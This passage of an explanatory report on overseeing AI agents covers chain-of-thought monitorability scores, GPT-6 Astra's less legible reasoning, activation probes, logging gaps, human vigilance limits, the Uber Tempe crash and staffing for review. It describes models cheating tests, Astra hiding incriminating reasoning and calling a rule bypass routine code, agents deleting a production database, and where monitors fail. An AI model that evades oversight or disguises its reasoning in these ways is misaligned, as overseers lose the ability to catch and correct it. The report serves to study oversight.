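- *Outcome-property*: the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats its tests.

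The usual score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it correctly leaves unflagged. One that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing, even if cheating is so rare that flagging nothing is right 99% of the time. But the score does not depend on how rare cheating is. The 200 agents together complete 200 tasks an hour, and the first monitor would wrongly flag almost 20 of those tasks.

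Scores from different papers may not be comparable because papers calculate them differently. For example, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) takes the square root of the score for outcome-property tests, which would turn 0.72 into 0.85, and reports only the hit rate for process tests.

Intervention tests need more care, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that illustrates this problem. For example, a model might answer one question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without it, the same number of responses per condition as in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It might give the hinted answer 24 times with the hint and 9 times without.

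1. The hint accounts for at least 24 − 9 = 15 of the 24 answers, or 62.5%.
2. The monitor reads the 24 chains of thought and reports the hint's influence in 12 of them, or 50%.
3. The score is 50 / 62.5 = 0.8.

But nobody knows which 15 answers the hint caused. If the 12 answers the monitor flagged are all among them, it detected 12 of 15, or 80%. If the 12 instead include all 9 answers the model would have given anyway, it detected only 3 of 15, or 20%. The score of 0.8 is therefore the most favourable reading of the result. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that researchers compute such scores from observed outcomes, but would need to know what the same model would have done without the hint.

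Chance can also bias the choice of test questions. Researchers discard questions on which the hint has no effect, because these can't test the monitor. If they use the same responses to choose the questions and compute the score, they will favour questions on which luck exaggerated the hint's effect. The Beam researchers choose questions with one batch of responses and score them with another, and OpenAI uses a related technique. OpenAI also withholds an outcome-property result if it has fewer than three cases of the behaviour. It withholds an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the cases show a detectable effect.

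OpenAI has released many of these tests but left out some that rely on private or restricted data. Outsiders can run the released tests only on models whose chain of thought they can read. The Beam researchers chose GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because it exposes its full chain of thought. Apollo Research had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 for its figures on test awareness. An ordinary deployer may also lack access to a model's chain of thought. According to Greptime, a recent version of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a field for reasoning tokens, but a token count shows only how much a model reasoned.

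### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this is because Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

According to the system card, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what it could see. The table shows the averages in the standard tests, in which nobody told the monitored model to hide anything.

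| Monitor | What it sees besides the inputs | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the text is long |
| Actions only | Outputs, tool calls and their results | Higher |
| Full context | Chain of thought, tool calls and their results | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decrease occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. In three of the tests, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares long chains of thought of equal length. This fits an earlier finding by Guan and colleagues that monitorability generally improves as models write more.

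Length doesn't explain everything. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave sensible medical reasons that looked independent and showed no sign of the influence. In a coding test, Astra described a trick for getting round the rules as ordinary code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and it may well be right, but an overseer who skims the text will miss a euphemism whether or not it is deliberate.

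The higher score for actions only partly reflects a real improvement. In two tests, Astra scored better because its final answers mentioned the hint more often. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, as researchers had arranged, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. Some differences came from the monitor's mistakes. In one test, a model relied on approval that the user gave in a later message, but a monitor limited to the chain of thought had no access to that message.

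OpenAI adds that its findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring and Astra sometimes did. This fairly describes the evidence on evasion, but it doesn't apply to the table, where scores fell without any such instruction.

OpenAI measures how well a model can control its chain of thought with CoT-Control, a suite of over 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep evidence out of it. But the connection between control and monitorability is loose. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across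 12 models, and the relationship varied with the type of instruction and the type of test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that without any chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon measures task length by how long the work takes a human. This result bears on the argument from working memory because, as the time horizon rises, models can do more without writing anything for an overseer to read. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but Astra already produces empty chains of thought in normal use.

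OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to harmful tasks that require little reasoning, such as deleting a storage volume. The company's main reassurance is that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. If that holds in use, overseers have less misconduct to find. But reading the chain of thought is one way to check whether it holds, and this is harder with Astra because its chain of thought contains less reasoning.

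The cause of the greater control is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that the model's architecture isn't responsible. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next token and so do more of their computation without text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and take further until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

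### Signals from inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest kind, researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b. For new activations h, the probe computes

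score = w · h + b

and flags the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. With h = (0.2, 1.5, −0.3), w = (1, 2, 0) and b = −2.5, the score is 0.2 + 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.7. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. This takes little time, because the model has computed the activations already.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a linear probe for detecting deception on Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, which included a scenario about concealed insider trading. They still judged that it didn't perform well enough to be a robust defence. Llama 3.3 is also far less capable than current models.

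A probe can work when the chain of thought is empty, which makes it attractive for a model like Astra. But it detects only what it was trained to detect, so a probe for deception won't flag an honest mistake about vol-c19. It can also respond to something that accompanied deception in the training examples, such as lying as a topic, and then flag a model that is summarising a spy novel. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model normally don't have.

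OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. The system it describes for monitoring Astra in use reads the text of the inputs, the chain of thought, and the tool calls with their results.

### Missing pieces

An agent can give part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. If the subagent runs in the same program, the same instrumentation can record its steps. If it runs on another company's servers, the caller's trace may contain only a request and a reply. Suppose the storage agent had passed its task to a remote cleaning service. Steps 2 to 5 would then be in that company's records, if anywhere, and the overseer would see only an instruction to free up space and a report of success. Open protocols have made this kind of delegation easier to set up, and Zhu and Cai describe one use as task exchange between "otherwise opaque agents". The protocols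 standardise the messages but don't make the remote agent any more observable.

Third-party tools create the same gap, and Rao and colleagues count fragmented logging among the obstacles to monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues observe that even inside one company, the details an overseer needs are spread across components that can change or disappear. The conventions provide a conversation identifier to link the records, but instrumentation only has to fill it in when it is available. Without it, someone has to match the records by timestamp, which is slow when 200 agents are running at once.

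Companies also discard records to save money. They may keep only one trace in ten, a practice called sampling. If the choice is random, the trace of any given incident has a 90% chance of being discarded. When a program decides at the start of a tool call whether to keep its record, the decision can't depend on how the call ends. Long messages can also exceed the storage system's size limits, and the conventions allow instrumentation to truncate them.

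Privacy limits how much of the record organisations can keep. Messages to an agent are likely to contain personal data, as OpenTelemetry warns, and so are the results of the agent's tools. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. These requirements conflict with storing everything in case somebody needs it later, and sometimes with legal duties to keep logs.

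OpenTelemetry considers recording full content in the trace best suited to cases where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are easy to satisfy. Its example is a pre-production environment, so the richest records may come from before the system has any real customers. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. In the version before the move, a shared format for those references had not yet been defined.

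Separate storage protects customers, but an overseer may see that the agent deleted something without having permission to find out what. The company may also keep the two parts for different lengths of time. If it erases content after 30 days and a customer reports missing files after six weeks, the overseers can still establish that an agent deleted a volume at 14:04:10, but the identifier vol-c19 will be gone.

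## What a person watching an AI system notices

Even a complete trace helps only if someone notices the important line. An overseer who reads that an agent has deleted the volume vol-c19 may stop to check what it held, or may go on to the next line, which probably looks much the same. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, first with radar operators and later with pilots, plant operators and drivers. They distinguish two reasons why an observer misses a harmful event. The observer may be unable to tell it from a harmless one, or may be able to tell them apart to some extent but want a lot of evidence before raising the alarm.

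### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a coding agent asks its user for permission before each command. The user judges how suspicious each command looks and rejects those that seem suspicious enough. Some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine, so the two groups overlap. Signal detection theory models the suspiciousness of each group as a bell curve, usually with the same spread. The user's *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the level of suspicion at which the user starts rejecting commands.

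Nobody can measure the impressions directly, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to calculate both numbers:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person flags harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. A high c means the person rarely flags either.

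For example, an overseer who catches 50% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 1. A colleague who catches 84% and wrongly flags 16% has the same d′ but a c of 0. The colleague catches more only because of a lower threshold, which also produces eight times as many false alarms. A manager who tells the overseer to be more careful can expect both more hits and more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the manager has to raise d′, perhaps with a clearer display or a better-informed overseer.

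The best threshold for judging a command dangerous depends on how common dangerous commands are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless commands and never seen a dangerous one will reasonably need strong evidence to believe that the next one is dangerous.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and had to report an occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter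 from the US National Research Council, their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more gradually.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have confirmed it. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. An interruption can restore performance for a while, as Mackworth found when people received a telephone call during the test.

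False alarms fall along with detections over the course of a watch, which suggests that observers often miss signals because they have raised their criterion for reporting one, rather than because tiredness stops them seeing it. They may raise it as they learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to make out, events come quickly, or the observer has to keep information in memory. Following agents live is such a task. Two hundred agents produce 200 new lines a minute, and a reader can recognise a misused credential only by remembering which credential the agent ought to be using.

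When harmless events come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, even if signals make up the same proportion of events. More frequent signals have the opposite effect. People who first practise with frequent signals also do better than others after signals become rare.

The evidence on complexity is harder to interpret. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout.

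These experiments mostly used faint, brief signals, whereas a permission prompt stops the agent and stays on the screen until someone answers. A person can't miss the prompt by looking away, but they can still answer it without reading it.

### People who supervise machines

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a broader problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because failures are rarer and operators get less practice.

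Such an operator loses what Mica Endsley calls *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An overseer of the storage agent could see the deletion command without understanding that vol-c19 held the production database. An overseer who did understand this might still expect to have 48 hours to undo the deletion. A display can show the overseer the command, but understanding and projection depend on knowledge that people acquire largely by doing the work themselves.

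Operators may also stop checking because the machine is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They found much the same for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to do nothing when it fails to warn them. Many people use a coding agent so that they can do something else while it works, which creates the main condition for complacency.

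### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a route Uber had mapped in advance, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera pointed at the operator.

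| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Accelerates to 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, then holds back from braking for one second without an alert | Is looking down |
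| About 1 | Is still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing went wrong. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times.

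Nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. According to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, investigators found that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see and avoid her.

The car could have alerted the operator sooner. Uber introduced the silent one-second delay because it worried that false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It gave the car a high threshold for reacting and relied on the operator to deal with whatever the car missed. This could work only if she was already watching the road, because one second is too little time to look up, work out what is happening and steer.

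The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors include Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its test cars. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings and couldn't document how often its managers had done so.

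The Uber operator had completed a three-week training course and knew that the company could dismiss her for using a phone, but neither was enough to keep her eyes on the road. A single crash can't show how often operators stop watching, and watching television is more blameworthy than losing concentration.

### One dangerous command

The best figures on how people monitor AI agents come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced that default with an automated check on several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change, including a controlled experiment on human approval.

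Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did not run anything dangerous.

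Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Anthropic also reports how often the tester and the check disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full set of outcomes:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
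|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to pass both the tester and the check, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is six more than the check caught by itself, so human approval would have been a poor backup in this test. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch.

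With 1,053 testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the result applies outside the test. People paid to work on a stranger's code, in an environment where they can't do real damage, may care less about a dangerous command than people whose own database is at risk. But the testers also knew that someone was assessing them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

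The fall from 17% to 5% may not mean that individual testers became less careful, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been careless from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment of the swap or how many testers were in each group.

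Anthropic also had a model grade real users' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits.

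The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve an action every few steps won't keep them safe, but he points out that the check still misses 11%. Anthropic found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, yet it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The two are compatible because someone who examines one important change a day is in a very different position from someone answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

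### What more caution would cost

A hit rate by itself can't show whether the testers failed to recognise danger or simply approved nearly everything. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts they rejected. It does report that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and so reject 3%. Taking this 3% as a false-alarm rate gives a rough estimate:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

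The criterion, c, is about 1.5, which is high. If the users kept this sensitivity but became cautious enough to match the automated check's 89%, they would also reject many more harmless prompts. Since z(89%) is 1.23, the z-score of their false-alarm rate would be 1.23 − 0.78 = 0.45, which corresponds to rejecting about 67% of harmless prompts. To reach 89% while still rejecting only 3% of the harmless prompts, they would need a d′ of 3.1.

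This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because the 13.6% comes from hired testers and the 3% from ordinary users. Users also reject prompts for reasons other than danger, such as a change of mind. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands automatically, so the 3% covers only the prompts that still appeared.

Still, the calculation suggests that approving nearly everything may be more reasonable than it seems. Suppose every action of the 200 agents needed approval, and one of the 12,000 actions in an hour would delete a database. At a 3% false-alarm rate, users would reject 360 harmless actions and have a 13.6% chance of stopping the deletion. At a 67% rate, they would reject about 8,000 and have an 89% chance. The extra caution is worthwhile only if the deletion does more damage than about 10,000 needless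 rejections, or 170 hours of work if each wastes a minute. Some deletions would be worse than that, but few users would tolerate such a system.

The published figures are consistent with two explanations for the fall during a session. If users kept rejecting 3% of harmless prompts throughout, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and they almost lost the ability to tell the commands apart. If d′ stayed at 0.78, they became less willing to reject anything, and their false-alarm rate fell from about 4% to under 1%. Anthropic writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which could produce either pattern. The testers' answers to harmless prompts would show which explanation is right, if the vendor kept them.

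### Plans and interruptions

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, thirteen times the rate for single permission requests. A plan comes at a natural pause, is written in ordinary language, and concerns whether the agent is about to build the right thing, which the user cares about.

The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, which is necessary for good monitoring but not sufficient. It does not measure how often they catch harmful plans. Nobody has established how many of the rejected plans were harmful, and many users probably rejected a plan because they preferred a different design. A plan can also omit the dangerous step. The PocketOS agent's plan, if it made one, probably would not have mentioned deleting the customer's database.

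Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the latter group's experience at roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

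One interpretation is that people learn where their attention is useful. They stop checking each step, watch the general direction of the work, and step in when something looks wrong. Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from a change in how people correct the agent. Someone who approves every action can correct it by refusing a prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt it. Interruptions can therefore rise even if people are no more watchful than before.

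Anthropic also notes that the default settings at the time required manual approval (text reposted under the study's title by The Greek Courier, 2026), so some of the change may be users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike working with agents also presumably gave up long before their 750th session. The study doesn't show that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. An overseer could interrupt twice as often and still miss the one command that matters, particularly if it takes effect within seconds.

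### How developers say they do it

Usage figures can't reveal what people look at or why. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. The developers described four kinds of work:

- *Control in advance*: they write standing instructions and list things that the agent must never delete.
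- *Planning together*: they draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into small pieces.
- *Monitoring in real time*: they watch the agent's actions or reasoning as it works.
- *Review afterwards*: they read the changes, run tests and ask for corrections.

Hardly anyone monitored in real time. Most looked at the agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to, and those who looked mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that was taking too long. One developer found that after half an hour or an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. Another said that redirecting an agent mid-run didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

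The developers had a harder time reviewing an agent's code than their own. One wanted to make a very small change, such as a font size, and spent a good deal of time working out how the code was organised. When an agent fixed a mistake, the developers felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other things. One approved every line for serious projects. Others took shortcuts, and the imaginary storage agent from the trace shows how each shortcut could fail.

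Several developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. The storage agent planned to list the volumes, which was harmless, and the plan didn't mention a deletion.

*Trusting the tests.* The developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A test for enough free space on the staging server might well have passed after the deletion.

People who skimmed glanced at summaries, file names and explanations for anything odd. The agent's summary, "Removed an unused staging volume, 310 GB freed", looks fine.

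Developers sometimes trust agents with unfamiliar work. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But two agents could agree and both be wrong, for example if both judged a volume by its size.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could check in full. That seems fair, since reading everything would remove much of the reason for using an agent. The shortcuts also show a weakness in the idea that people monitor better at a coarser level, because a developer who puts most effort into the plan needs an independent way to check whether the agent followed it.

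Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so the sample can't show how common each habit is. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. Agents now work for longer at a time than they did in summer 2025. The study records what people said they did and doesn't count how many errors they caught.

### Proposed remedies

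Mitchell and colleagues think people are bad at overseeing agents partly because doing it makes them worse at it. As users delegate more, they practise their own skills less and lose track of the work, so they become less able to judge the agent's next action. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and further training produces more such summaries.

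Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Research on vigilance and complacency gives good reason to expect lapses of attention. The claim about lasting damage to skills relies more on developers' self-reports and on studies of other activities, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent. The paper offers a plausible mechanism for the feedback loop but no case in which researchers observed the whole loop.

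The paper sorts its remedies into six groups. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people overseeing agents. The last column of the table compares the remedies with the evidence above.

| Group | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation | Some evidence from people taking AI advice on single decisions, but they may dislike it |
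| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where judgment is necessary, or presents related changes together | Indirect: users examine plans more than single prompts, and people detect more when events come slowly |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants known errors and counts how many the overseers catch | Good as a way to measure attention, less certain as a way to improve it |
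| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Mixed: training helped in some vigilance tasks, but simple practice doesn't cure complacency |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Good for continuous watching, untested for permission prompts |
| Role design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it | Plausible, with little direct measurement |

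Role design is difficult in practice for coding agents because the overseer is usually the user, who wants the task finished. Separating the roles means paying a second person. Uber used to have a second operator in its test cars but stopped. After the crash, it brought the second operator back and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, which the NTSB considered a first step.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this, because it covered single sessions, not months of use. The rise in interruptions suggests that users do adapt, though in ways that may leave individual dangerous commands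 unread. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that a tired person may not read an explanation either, and that a wrong explanation can make the person more confident.

Nobody has yet demonstrated an agent trained so well that it doesn't need careful oversight, though some people expect such agents. Vigilance research has found that people detect a smaller share of signals as these become rarer, so the overseers of an agent that goes wrong less often would probably miss a larger proportion of its mistakes. The agent could still cause less harm overall.

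Planted errors, which the paper calls canaries, would counteract this by making signals more frequent, and the vigilance experiments suggest that the benefit can last after signals become rare again. They also let a company measure its own overseers' hit rate instead of relying on Anthropic's testers. The company could record the overseers' answers to harmless prompts at the same time and calculate d′ from one population instead of two.

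The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers might use to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better. An overseer who learns to recognise the planted commands could catch them all and still approve a real one that should be stopped. Monitoring also fails if nobody looks at the results. More than twenty minutes before the Tempe crash, the camera in the car recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds, but nobody at Uber was watching.

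## How many people and how much time monitoring takes

Uber could have paid someone to watch the camera live, but the number of people needed for live monitoring rises with the number of machines. Monitoring capacity is the amount of activity that the available people and tools can review well enough and soon enough to act. A company can estimate it before deploying any agents if it knows how much the agents will do, how long a review takes and how quickly each kind of harm becomes permanent.

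### The deadline

An intervention prevents a harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

This is the earlier condition, D + R < T, with the response time split into deciding and acting. Better information, such as the name of the database behind an identifier, helps a reviewer decide faster, and a working stop button helps them act faster. HPOG, a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, expects anyone who must respond to an alarm to understand its cause quickly, know from training what to do next, and have enough time to do it.

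Suppose an agent sells shares on a company's behalf, and the exchange fills each order within a tenth of a second. Nobody can notice a mistaken order and cancel it in that time. The company can buy the shares back, but perhaps at a worse price. Any human review has to happen before the order goes out, so the company might hold large orders for approval and cap the size of the rest.

Reviewers have more time to restore a deleted file if the storage service keeps it for 48 hours. Suppose someone reviews the day's deletions every weekday at 6 p.m., takes an hour to check whether anybody needed a file, and restores it in ten minutes. This works for deletions from Monday to Thursday. But if an agent deletes a file at 6:30 p.m. on Friday, the service erases it at 6:30 p.m. on Sunday, almost a day before the next review. The company needs a weekend reviewer or a longer recovery period.

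When quality declines slowly, the harm builds up gradually. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. No single error explains the loss, and a reviewer who saw one discount at a time might well have approved each of them. In a case like this, the company has to set its own deadline for catching the problem. If it can bear a loss of $500 and the machine loses $25 a day, it has 20 days, so checking the accounts weekly is often enough. A later version of the system, at the *Wall Street Journal*, also gave away a PlayStation 5, which a weekly check would have revealed only after someone had taken it home.

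### An hour of work by 200 agents

The 200 coding agents take 12,000 actions an hour. If a person needs 20 seconds to read and judge an action, reviewing an hour of activity takes 240,000 seconds, or 66.7 hours. The company would need about 67 people reviewing at once, one for every three agents.

Twenty seconds may be enough to review a test run or a file that an agent has read, but not to find out what vol-c19 held. If one action in a hundred needs another ten minutes of investigation, those 120 investigations add 20 hours of work, and the company needs 87 people.

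Each monitoring seat also needs several people to keep it occupied day and night, because people take breaks and go home. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who remotely help their self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, reported 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the workstation. Tesla reported about 7.5 hours of active work per shift. Someone who works five shifts like Tesla's covers 37.5 of the 168 hours in a week, so one seat takes about 4.5 people, before holidays and illness. At that rate, 67 seats take about 300 people, and the company would employ more reviewers than agents.

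Reviewers could check a random sample instead. A 5% sample contains 600 actions an hour, which take 3.3 person-hours to review, so four people could keep up.

### What a sample misses

Suppose an agent copies customer records to the wrong server 20 times. A random 5% sample of its actions has a 95% chance of missing each copy. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 64%.

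A reviewer who samples a copy still has to notice it. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of what they see, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, their chance of sampling and catching any one copy is 0.05 × 0.136 = 0.0068. Their chance of catching at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9932²⁰, or about 13%.

| Times the agent repeats the act | Chance that at least one enters the sample | Chance that a reviewer catches at least one |
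|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |
| 440 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The last column is calculated as if each viewing gave reviewers an independent chance to notice the act. But reviewers may either recognise this kind of act every time or never recognise it, in which case seeing it again doesn't help. Their chance of catching an act repeated 20 times would then be only 0.64 × 0.136, or about 9%.

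The company could also sample whole tasks instead of individual actions. Reading one task in twenty from start to finish takes about the same time as reading one action in twenty, and it lets the reviewer see each action in context. But if the agent makes all 20 copies during one task, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 5%, compared with 64% when sampling individual actions.

Random samples are much better for measuring how common an error is. Suppose 2% of finished tasks normally contain a mistake, and the share doubles to 4%. Reviewers who recognise every mistake need to check about 390 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 tasks a day, this takes about eight days. That may be soon enough to catch a slow decline in quality, but random sampling does not help against a single harmful action, such as an agent deleting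 a database.

### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

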